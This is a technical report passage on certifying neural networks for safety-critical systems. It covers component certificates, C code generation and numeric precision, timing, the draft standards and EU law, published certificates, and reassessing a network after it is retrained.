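Companies that make chips and operating systems don't know which product their components will be used in. ISO 26262 therefore lets them develop a component as a "safety element out of context", based on assumed requirements. A certificate for the element confirms that it meets those requirements if the customer follows the conditions in its safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, has a chapter on using such elements.

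A chip sold with an ASIL D certificate may meet that level only in its lockstep cores, with the GPU certified to a lower level. The safety manual may also require the application to run a self-test, for example every 100 milliseconds. A manufacturer that leaves out the test because it slows the neural network can no longer rely on the certificate.

A certificate also applies to a specific version. Apex.AI's certification covers its own fork of ROS 2, so a team cannot claim it if they use the public version or modify the certified version without assessing the change.

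For an operating system, the certificate typically supports claims about timing and separation. ZVEI's guideline has separate parts on "maximum ASIL design" and "mixed ASIL design". In a maximum design, the manufacturer develops all the software on a computer to the highest level any part needs. In a mixed design, each part keeps its own level, and the manufacturer has to show that the less critical parts cannot disturb the others. A mixed design is the only practical choice for a vehicle computer that also runs a large amount of ordinary software, and it depends heavily on the operating system or hypervisor to keep the parts separate.

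The platform's certificate does not cover the model. A network can fail to detect a child even when the chip has no faults, the memory is protected and the computation finishes on time. The certificate spares the manufacturer from proving again that the processor does arithmetic correctly, but the manufacturer still needs separate evidence about training data, recall and monitoring. An assessor who sees "runs on an ASIL D platform" in a safety case should therefore ask what ASIL the manufacturer claims for the network and where the evidence is.

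### Generating simple C code

On the native route, engineers avoid most of these tools by turning the network into a short, plain program. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator for this purpose, which the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse developed together. The generator takes a finished feed-forward network, in which data only moves from input to output, and writes C code that existing analysis tools can handle.

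The generator reads the network's description, puts its layers in order and writes a piece of C for each one. Simplified, the code for a layer with 5 inputs and 128 outputs looks like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < 128; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 5; j++)
        sum += weight[i][j] * input[j];
    output[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

A reviewer can match each loop to a layer in the design. Each loop always runs a fixed number of times, and the program reserves all its memory in advance. If each inner iteration takes at most 20 cycles and the rest of each outer iteration at most 30, the layer takes at most 128 × (5 × 20 + 30) = 16,640 cycles. The tool OTAWA does this kind of calculation for the whole network, based on the compiled code.

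The user then has to check that the C program matches the trained network. ONERA's *ACETONE* repository describes how to do this by running the same inputs through Keras and the compiled program, then comparing the outputs. Its examples use 1,000 inputs each for a collision avoidance network and LeNet-5, a small image network. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* reports early results for four small networks, with the largest differences ranging from zero to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

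Plain code is not necessarily slower than other software for small processors. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* describes another generator, whose code had a measured worst-case running time 62 per cent lower on average than that of TensorFlow Lite, a popular package for running networks on small devices. The comparison doesn't cover GPUs, which do thousands of multiplications at once.

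### A safety-related profile for ONNX

A code generator needs an exact description of each operation in the network. ONNX is the obvious candidate because most training frameworks can export to it, but its designers did not write it for certification. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it defined 193 operators. Valot and colleagues found that some definitions lack critical details, and that the format does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number type. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so if a network adds 1 to 127, one chip may return 127 and another −128.

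Operator definitions also change between versions. From version 13 of the operator set onwards, Softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, works along a different dimension of the data by default. The same network can give different answers if one tool reads it as version 12 and another as version 13. Without a record of the ONNX version, an assessor cannot tell which function a proof is about. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for the questions that engineers put to verifiers, stresses recording the version with every verification task and notes that people sometimes leave it out.

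SONNX, a working group within the ONNX community, is writing a safety-related profile that fills these gaps. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research organisation CEA. Jenn's 2026 conference paper, *SONNX*, presents the group's first results and describes its aim as meeting industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard.

Each operator has a description in words, mathematics and examples, followed by a formal specification at two levels. The upper level states what the operator calculates, and the lower level states how a program calculates it. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* reports that the group has proved that the lower level matches the upper one, so C code extracted from the lower level keeps the intended behaviour. A second paper does the same for how operators connect into a network. Both were accepted at conferences in 2026.

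The result is a verified reference implementation. A manufacturer could run its optimised code and the slow reference on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Critical Software is a member describing its own work. A reference for some operators also does not help with a network that uses others.

Manufacturers should not treat ONNX's existing checks as safety evidence. The assurance case for ONNX's core software (ONNX, 2026) concerns security, such as reading untrusted files without corrupting memory. It describes the tool that checks whether a model is valid as working on a "best-effort basis".

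### When the deployed model differs from the tested one

A deployed network normally differs slightly from the trained one. Engineers need to know how large these differences can be while the earlier test results still hold, and Valot and colleagues show how to derive that limit from the performance requirements.

One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest permitted error is 1.0, and the trained network's largest error is 0.55, so on this measure conversion may change a prediction by about 0.44. The strictest measure is the share of the variation in true values that the network explains. It has to be at least 0.83, and the trained network reaches 0.841, which leaves room for a change of only 0.008. They then compared the outputs of several versions with those of the trained network on 4,288 samples:

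| Version | Largest change in a prediction | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit generated C on an embedded chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The two floating-point formats use the same amount of memory, but BF16 keeps fewer digits and covers a wider range. A test report that gives the format only as "16-bit" is therefore incomplete. Many vehicle computers use 8-bit integers, which would presumably fail here too unless the engineers retrained the network to work with them.

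A second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, had a limit of 0.015. Valot and colleagues rejected BF16 and 14-bit integers for it, although the largest change they list for each is 0.01, within the limit. The figures may have been truncated to one significant digit, and an assessor would need the full values to check.

By the 3/*p* rule, finding no excessive change in 4,288 samples only shows that fewer than about 1 in 1,400 inputs exceed the limit. This is hardly a concern for the 32-bit C code, whose largest change was less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. For FP16, the largest change was more than a third of the limit, so an unusual input could exceed it. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may not be enough and suggest setting a maximum probability for exceeding the limit.

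Reduced precision tends to do most harm in rare situations. To store parameters as 8-bit integers, engineers divide their range into about 250 steps. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008. A single parameter of 10 widens each step to about 0.08, so a parameter of 0.03 rounds to zero. Engineers also set the range for the values computed inside the network, usually by running sample images through it. If all the samples are daylight scenes, oncoming headlights at night may produce values outside the range, which the program clips to the nearest limit.

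Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose the trained detector gets 9,700 of 10,000 images right and the converted one gets 9,690. The net loss is 10 images, but conversion may have corrected errors on 50 images and introduced errors on 60 others, all of them night scenes. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions image by image and group the disagreements by scenario.

Some mismatches arise before the network runs. If the training software supplies colours in the order red, green, blue and the vehicle's camera software supplies blue first, the detector receives images with red and blue swapped. It may still work well enough that nobody notices at first. Shrinking images by a different method from the one used in training causes subtler errors. A test that feeds already prepared images to both versions will miss these faults, so at least some tests have to start with the raw camera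 recording.

The same comparison determines whether a proof still holds after conversion. Suppose engineers have proved that a braking-distance network over-estimates by at least 5 metres. If the C version never differs from it by more than 0.1 metres, the C version still over-estimates by at least 4.9 metres. However, the 0.1-metre limit must hold for every input the proof covers, and a comparison on 1,000 samples does not establish that.

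### When the analysable version is too slow

Generated C code works well for small networks. The early ACETONE results give a worst-case limit of about 91 million cycles for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and five layers in between. At a billion cycles a second, this takes 0.09 seconds, which is fast enough for a collision avoidance system that issues advice once a second.

In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues calculated that a network based on GoogLeNet, an image recognition design from 2014, could take up to 29 billion processor cycles to process one image. At a billion cycles a second, that is 29 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 800 metres in that time.

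An extension of the ACETONE code generator spreads the model's work over four cores, because the aviation industry is not yet ready to put dedicated AI accelerators on board. The generator decides in advance which core runs each layer and when. The cores exchange data through shared memory, and a flag stops each core from reading data before it is complete.

| Part of the network | One core | Four cores | Saving |
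|---|---|---|---|
| Section with parallel branches | 4.81 billion cycles | 2.60 billion cycles | 46% |
| Whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |

The overall saving is small because two early layers account for 83 per cent of the time and the generator does not split individual layers between cores. Splitting those layers beforehand, which Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave to the user, would help. But even a perfect split among four cores would only reduce the 29 seconds to about 7.

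The absolute figures need care because OTAWA had no model of the chip the researchers wanted to use, so they calculated the limits for a different one. On the intended chip they could only take measurements, which showed the same 8 per cent saving overall but only 31 per cent in the parallel section, partly because cores waited for each other. They also assumed a margin for how much the cores slow one another down when using shared memory, rather than analysing it. In the measurements, four cores reading the input at once interfered heavily with one another. A manufacturer would have to justify the margin before relying on the calculated limits.

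If the truck needs 10 images a second, the network is 290 times too slow at the assumed clock speed. Halving an image's width and height cuts the work in most image layers to about a quarter. Four halvings would be almost enough, but they would shrink a 224 by 224 pixel image to 14 by 14, too small for anyone to recognise a crouching person.

Teams can find out early that a network is too slow for the hardware by counting its multiplications and estimating realistically how many cycles each will take. Otherwise, they may first notice the problem as dropped images or late results once the software runs on the vehicle. Late results are easy to overlook because they still count as correct when compared with the labelled images. But a car at 100 kilometres per hour moves almost 6 metres in 200 milliseconds, so the test has to record when each image was taken and when the brakes received the result,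 with all the other software running at full load.

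## Getting the system assessed, and assessed again after a change

Someone independent of the developers has to examine the evidence for a safety function before a customer can rely on its integrity level. A change to the network, the chip or the place of use can invalidate part of that evidence, and the manufacturer then has to find out which part.

### Who assesses a safety function

IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor at higher SILs. At SIL 1, a colleague who did not work on the project may do the assessment, but at SIL 4 a separate organisation must do it. Vehicles and aircraft also need permission from a public authority.

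| Industry | Who examines the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | An independent person or company, and in some cases a body authorised under EU law | A report, and often a certificate for a component or machine |
| Cars | An ISO 26262 assessor, who may work for the car maker, and in Europe an approval authority | A report on the function and an approval for the vehicle type |
| Railways | An independent safety assessor, then a national or EU authority | A report and an authorisation to run the train |
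| Aviation | The authority itself, such as EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States | An approval for the aircraft or equipment, not for the software alone |

The assessor receives the hazard analysis, safety requirements, design, test reports and safety case. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), who works for the assessment company exida, lists seven techniques for assessing conventional software that do not apply directly to a typical AI model, including tracing, coverage analysis and tests at internal interfaces. That leaves testing the whole model from outside and asking whether there is enough data, whether it covers the whole operational design domain, and whether customers will use the model in situations that match the data.

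ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how a manufacturer should answer these questions. O'Brien notes that there is no agreement yet on how to show that the AI risk is acceptably low. The railway project safe.trAIn (2025) also found that no standard in its industry contains a generally accepted method for developing AI that meets a SIL. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same evidence. A team can make this less likely by agreeing on the acceptance criteria with its assessor before it collects any data.

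On the native route the assessor has more to read. The property is an inequality, the reference model is conventional engineering, and the proof either succeeded or failed. But the assessor also has to trust the verifier. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a rule for AI-based tools that would be sensible here too. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. If a separate program checks the verifier's written proofs, the verifier might not need qualification.

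### The standards in autumn 2026

Most of the documents that would settle these questions are still drafts.

| Document | Status | Adapted model | Native model | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Supplies the extra requirements for Class II | Not needed for Class I under the draft of IEC 61508 | No limit in its published scope |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Part 2 in final draft | Class II, together with TS 22440 | Class I, directly | SIL 4 |
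| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Supervised learning that ends before release | Same rules | DAL C |
| EASA's framework | Proposals | Evidence in proportion to the risk | Same rules | No single limit |

**ISO/IEC TS 22440** will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* points out that nobody can certify a product against TR 5469 alone, because it is only guidance. A joint group from the international committees for AI and for functional safety is writing TS 22440, according to BSI, the British standards body. The project entry at DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for three cases: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function. Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 contains examples. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety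 and AI systems*, from the Serbian standards institute ISS, lists Part 3 as a committee draft, with voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

**IEC 61508.** Britain's BSI and Albania's DPS both publish details of the third edition, titled *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to Class I algorithms as it does to other software, but to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The clause does not mention Class III, so it provides no route to compliance for a model in that class.

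This is the clearest advantage that any of the drafts gives the native route. A small network whose properties engineers can prove would need only IEC 61508, and the draft sets no lower ceiling for it than for hand-written code. An adapted camera network needs both IEC 61508 and TS 22440, which may not be published at the same time. DPS lists Part 2 of the third edition of IEC 61508 as registered for final approval on 29 May 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 comes later, IEC 61508 will refer manufacturers of Class II models to requirements that do not yet exist in final form.

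The drafts are not fully consistent either. In the text at BSI, the clause in Part 3, which covers software, lumps all three classes together in a sentence that seems to be missing words, so a manufacturer should not cite it as permission to use a Class III model.

**ARP6983 / ED-324.** The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing this guideline jointly for aircraft and air traffic systems. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft, which covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Engineers group the model and its data processing into a "machine learning constituent", and existing standards apply outside it.

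The first issue of the guideline covers levels only up to DAL C, which is for failures that may injure people but are unlikely to kill them. The same limit applies to a verified braking-distance network and an adapted camera network, because a proof does not raise it. If the hazard assessment gives the learned constituent a higher level, the team cannot use the guideline unless it arranges the architecture so that the constituent needs only DAL C. Existing aviation guidance allows this in some cases, for instance when an independent element at DAL A can prevent the accident on its own.

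The presentation treats a released model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This wording does not easily fit a detector that misses one obstacle in 200, but the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so "correct" presumably means that the model meets them. It also allows qualification with open problem reports, which record known defects, much as safe.trAIn did in its "Section 2½".

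An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The joint committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the document and June 2027 for the supporting use cases and explanations. A later issue will cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

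**EASA**, the European aviation regulator, grades AI by the human's role, from Level 0, which processes information without any link to a decision, to Level 3, which may act with little or no human intervention. These levels do not correspond to DALs. A system that advises a pilot is Level 1 even if bad advice could destroy the aircraft.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. In June 2026, EASA also proposed a third issue of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and accepted comments on it until 12 August. Symbolic AI includes explicit rules like those ELEKTRA used, so the guidance would cover some native designs more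 clearly.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun alerting as a likely first approval, followed by the detection of other aircraft. Airbus studied its provable networks for the first of these functions. EASA's overview of September 2026 lists rules, guidance and research, but no approved system.

### EU law on AI safety components

The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines may check their own compliance. But manufacturers of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and of machines that contain such systems, need a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to examine products.

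The phrase is ambiguous. The truck's depth network is frozen before delivery, so its manufacturer might conclude that the rule does not apply because the network's behaviour no longer evolves. A cautious manufacturer would assume that the rule applies, because the network learned its behaviour, and would consult a notified body early. Calling the model native does not help answer this question, since certified training is also machine learning.

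The EU AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if it is part of a product that certain EU laws cover and that needs a third-party assessment. The provider must then manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The act does not require a safety integrity level (SIL), and it does not favor either adapting existing AI or building AI for safety-critical use from the start.

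*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists itself, such as safety components in energy supply or road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guides that give August 2026 and August 2027 are out of date. A machine builder should also check the amended text for how duties are divided between the two laws. The European Commission has published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk, with a comment period ending on 23 June 2026 (*EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*, Digital Watch, 2026).

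For cars, trains and aircraft, the act mostly applies through each industry's own rules. In aviation, this happens through EASA's rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, so a manufacturer of an aircraft system will find the act's requirements in EASA's specifications.

Notified bodies also need methods for judging a learned model. TÜV SÜD, a notified body for machinery, acknowledges that few established procedures produce AI test results with the statistical validity and traceability that an assessment needs. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose software tests a model without access to its parameters or training data and reports confidence limits. Both companies sell this kind of testing, which is useful if a supplier refuses to reveal its model. It does not reduce the number of trials that a strict safety level requires, or replace evidence about the development process.

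### A camera sensor at SIL 1

At least one manufacturer says it has a certificate for a learned safety function. In April 2025 the Czech company Invanta announced SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, for a camera sensor called NeuraSafe. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the sensor detects people in a critical zone and stops the machine or prevents it from starting. Brno Region says a neural network inside the sensor analyses the camera image.

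*NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích*, in the Czech trade publication Technický týdeník, attributes the certificate to TÜV, a name several inspection companies share. A robot can slow down when someone enters an outer warning zone and stop when they enter an inner one. Unlike a laser barrier, the sensor distinguishes people from trolleys and materials, so it causes fewer unnecessary stops.

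If the certificate covers the network's ability to detect people, it is an important precedent, because it would show that an assessor accepted learned perception inside a safety function. None of the three accounts gives a dangerous failure rate, a recall figure or the lighting in which the sensor may work, or explains how the assessor judged the network. A buyer would need the certificate, the assessment report and the safety manual to find out.

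Testing for SIL 1 is at least conceivable. By the 3/*p* rule, it needs about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier product, NeuraSmart, and 70 cameras running continuously would collect those hours in about six months. But somebody would have to record every person the cameras missed, and experience with one product counts for another only if the model and conditions are similar enough.

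The sensor is also only part of a safety function. The draft of IEC 61508 allows engineers to apply the standard to such a part, but does not provide a final SIL for it. Suppose the sensor fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the safety controller 2 × 10⁻⁶ times and the switches that cut the power 4 × 10⁻⁶ times. Each rate is below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵, but together they add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so the complete stop function does not meet SIL 1.

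Whether the sensor makes a workplace truly safe, as Technický týdeník concludes it does, depends on the hazard. SIL 1 can be enough for a machine that could bruise a hand, but a heavy robot arm can kill, so its protective stop will often need SIL 2.

No public certificate appears to exist for a learned safety function at SIL 2 or above. The same seems to be true of the performance levels that ISO 13849 uses for machinery, and no public certificate clearly assigns an ASIL to a trained network. Manufacturers do not have to publish certificates, so unpublished ones may exist.

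### How to read a certificate

In May 2026 the chip design company Synopsys announced a certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) lists more confidence in "real-time vehicle decision systems" among the certification's advantages. A hurried reader could mistake this for an assessor's approval of a driving model.

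The certified product is MACsec, a block of circuitry that chip makers can build into their own chips to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate data on a vehicle's Ethernet network. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026), the certifier's own announcement from March, describes this as the first use of the standard for a single component, after earlier uses mostly for complete AI systems or models. It links the certification to AI on the grounds that a fault in a component must not affect safety-critical AI decisions.

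That purpose is reasonable, because even a perfect detector can give a dangerous result if somebody tampers with a camera image on its way to the network or the image arrives late. But the block does not detect anything itself, so its certificate would still be correct if a car containing it missed every pedestrian.

Synopsys supplies the block with a safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report. As with other component certificates, a chip maker has to check the exact version and the conditions of use. The report should also explain which clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 the assessor considered relevant. Clauses about training data, for example, hardly apply to a block that encrypts messages.

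Four other announcements can mislead readers in similar ways: StradVision (2022), *aiMotive's aiWare4 Neural Processing Unit achieves ASIL B certification* (Brook-Jones, 2023), Sonatus (2024) and *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*.

| Product | Level | What the assessor certified | What remains for the car maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| StradVision's camera software | None stated | The development and management process | Evidence that the network detects well enough |
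| aiMotive's aiWare4 | ASIL B | A processor design for neural networks | Evidence for every network that runs on it |
| Sonatus's Automator Safety Interlock | ASIL D | A module that checks requested actions | Evidence that the module's rules suit the vehicle |
| Helm.ai's camera perception | ASIL B(D) | Unnamed components of the system | Finding out whether the networks are among them |

The Helm.ai certificate is the most interesting because it could cover a learned function. However, the announcement does not identify the certified components, which might be the conventional software around the networks. The level, B(D), covers only half of a split ASIL D requirement, so the car maker still needs an independent second element.

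The draft of IEC 61508 could also cause confusion because it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including Class III. A supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer even though no known measures can make the model running on it acceptable.

### What a retrained model obliges each route to repeat

Suppose the truck's manufacturer retrains the depth network with 5,000 additional images of people in dark coats. The network's earlier test results then no longer count automatically. The table compares the depth network with a small braking-distance network that engineers have proved correct against a reference.

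| Change | Adapted depth network with a monitor | Native braking-distance network |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Repeat the statistical tests and check for new errors that the monitor shares | Run the proofs again |
| New sensor | Collect new images, probably retrain, then test | Check that the new sensor's range and errors stay within the proven set |
| New chip or compiler | Compare outputs, timing and memory protection | The same, and check that rounding stays within the proof's margin |
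| New place of use | Extend or reweight the tests | Check that the inputs and the reference still fit |
| New brakes | Recalculate the stopping distance | Change the reference, retrain and prove again |

Rerunning a proof takes little human work once the team has specified the property and has the tools, and it takes little computing time for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. The proof may fail for a retrained network, though, and the team then has to train another.

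Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad model will pass by chance. If a team tests 12 versions in a year on separate data, each exactly at the limit with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Reusing the same test data doesn't solve this, because the developers gradually learn what it contains. An assessor should ask how many versions failed before the one in the safety case.

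Moving the system to a new site takes less work if the team knows which conditions affect the network. O'Brien recommends identifying these conditions, measuring the failure rate under each and predicting the rate at the new site from how often each occurs there. In an invented example, a network misses 1 person in 1,000 in bright aisles and 20 in 1,000 in dim ones. A warehouse that is 95 per cent bright would have a miss rate of about 0.2 per cent. One that is 60 per cent bright would have a rate of about 0.9 per cent, so it would need better lighting or a new safety case.

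### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer can ask the assessor to approve a plan for future changes together with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test each new version and what could go wrong. It may then release, without a new application, versions that stay within the plan.

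For the truck, the plan might permit retraining with more images from the same camera, but not a new architecture or a looser threshold. Each new version would have to pass a fresh test, do no worse on any important group of people, and detect every person an earlier version is known to have missed. If a new version failed, the trucks would keep the old one. The manufacturer should settle these conditions before it sees the new model, since it will be tempted to relax them afterwards.

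EU law can accommodate this approach. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Machinery Regulation also defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. This could apply to a warehouse operator that retrains the network on its own images.

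Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, extend the idea to the whole period of operation. They define a certified region of behaviour and surroundings, and measure how far the system has moved outside it:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

Here B is the certified region, S(t) is the state of the system at time t, and d is the distance between them, which is zero when the state is inside the region. They acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance as a single number, so operators have to use substitutes such as task performance, output statistics and sensor logs, each with its own threshold.

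The proposal is most useful in how it handles a changed environment. If the warehouse, rather than the robot, has gradually changed, the old certificate no longer describes the place where the robot works, so the operator needs a new certification or a revised operational design domain. If the robot itself gets worse, the operator restricts or suspends it. Any confirmed failure also becomes a compulsory test in the next certification.

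Eide and Holt's paper is a draft from a small company and contains no trial of the method. Poorly chosen measurements would make a drifting system look stable. The method also does not act on a single bad reading until a second one or other evidence confirms it, which prevents a faulty sensor from shutting down the robot but could delay the response to a real problem. Collisions and excessive force, however, trigger a safe transition at once.

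### Updating only part of the safety case

A safety case can limit the work of reassessment if its parts are separate enough. When the truck's network changes, the arguments about the brakes, the power supply and the monitor's code can stay as they are if their assumptions still hold. Engineers call this an incremental safety case.

The assumptions are difficult because retraining the network can invalidate them even when the monitor is unchanged. In the earlier example, the monitored AI had 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If a retrained network produces unsafe outputs twice as often, the rate doubles to 10⁻⁶, which is no longer below the SIL 2 limit, and the argument for the monitor is no longer sufficient. The safety case should therefore state the highest permitted rate of unsafe outputs, so that engineers can check each new network against it.

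A guard that stays the same when new functions are added can save work. Sonatus's platform lets car makers add automated functions to vehicles already on the road, and its interlock checks every action these functions request. The interlock had to meet about 150 safety requirements, but car makers should not have to repeat that work for a new function that requests only actions the interlock's rules already cover. If a function requests a new kind of action, the interlock needs new rules, which somebody has to assess.

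This avoids less work for camera systems. A monitor with its own radar may remain valid after the network is retrained, but the team still has to measure whether the retrained network fails in the same conditions as the radar.

### Products that last 30 years

Trains, aircraft and large machines may stay in service for 30 years, whereas a phone maker can stop supporting a model after a few. A certificate issued in the first year has to remain meaningful for all 30.

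Suppose a railway retrains its obstacle detector once a year and tests each version on 299 fresh demands to support a 1 per cent limit on its failure rate. Over 30 years, it needs 8,970 demands without a failure. Even a detector that fails on only 0.1 per cent of demands would fail about eight of the 30 tests by chance. After each failed test, the railway would need to run a longer test or produce another version.

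The railway could freeze the network instead, but its surroundings will change. Training data from 30 years ago would have contained no images of people on electric scooters. O'Brien notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a process for keeping the AI safe in operation, including the evaluation of safety-related events and periodic maintenance. A manufacturer that cannot afford reassessment may keep a model with known weaknesses in service.

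Functions that suit AI built for safety-critical use from the start tend to need fewer changes. For example, the relation between a motor's rotor angle and its currents will be the same in 30 years, although worn parts and replacement motors may differ from the model that engineers validated. A four-input network that learns this relation may need retraining less often than a pedestrian detector, which can encounter new kinds of pedestrian.

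Chip makers will stop producing the original processor long before the train is scrapped, so both routes have to allow for a change of hardware. Engineers can recompile a short C program for a new chip, compare its outputs and recalculate its timing. If the original network depends on a graphics processor and on libraries without source code, the supplier may no longer offer a compatible version. The railway then has to convert the network again and repeat much of the testing, possibly without the people who trained it. To prepare for this, it should keep the training data, labels, software versions and random starting values from the beginning, along with a computer that can still run them.
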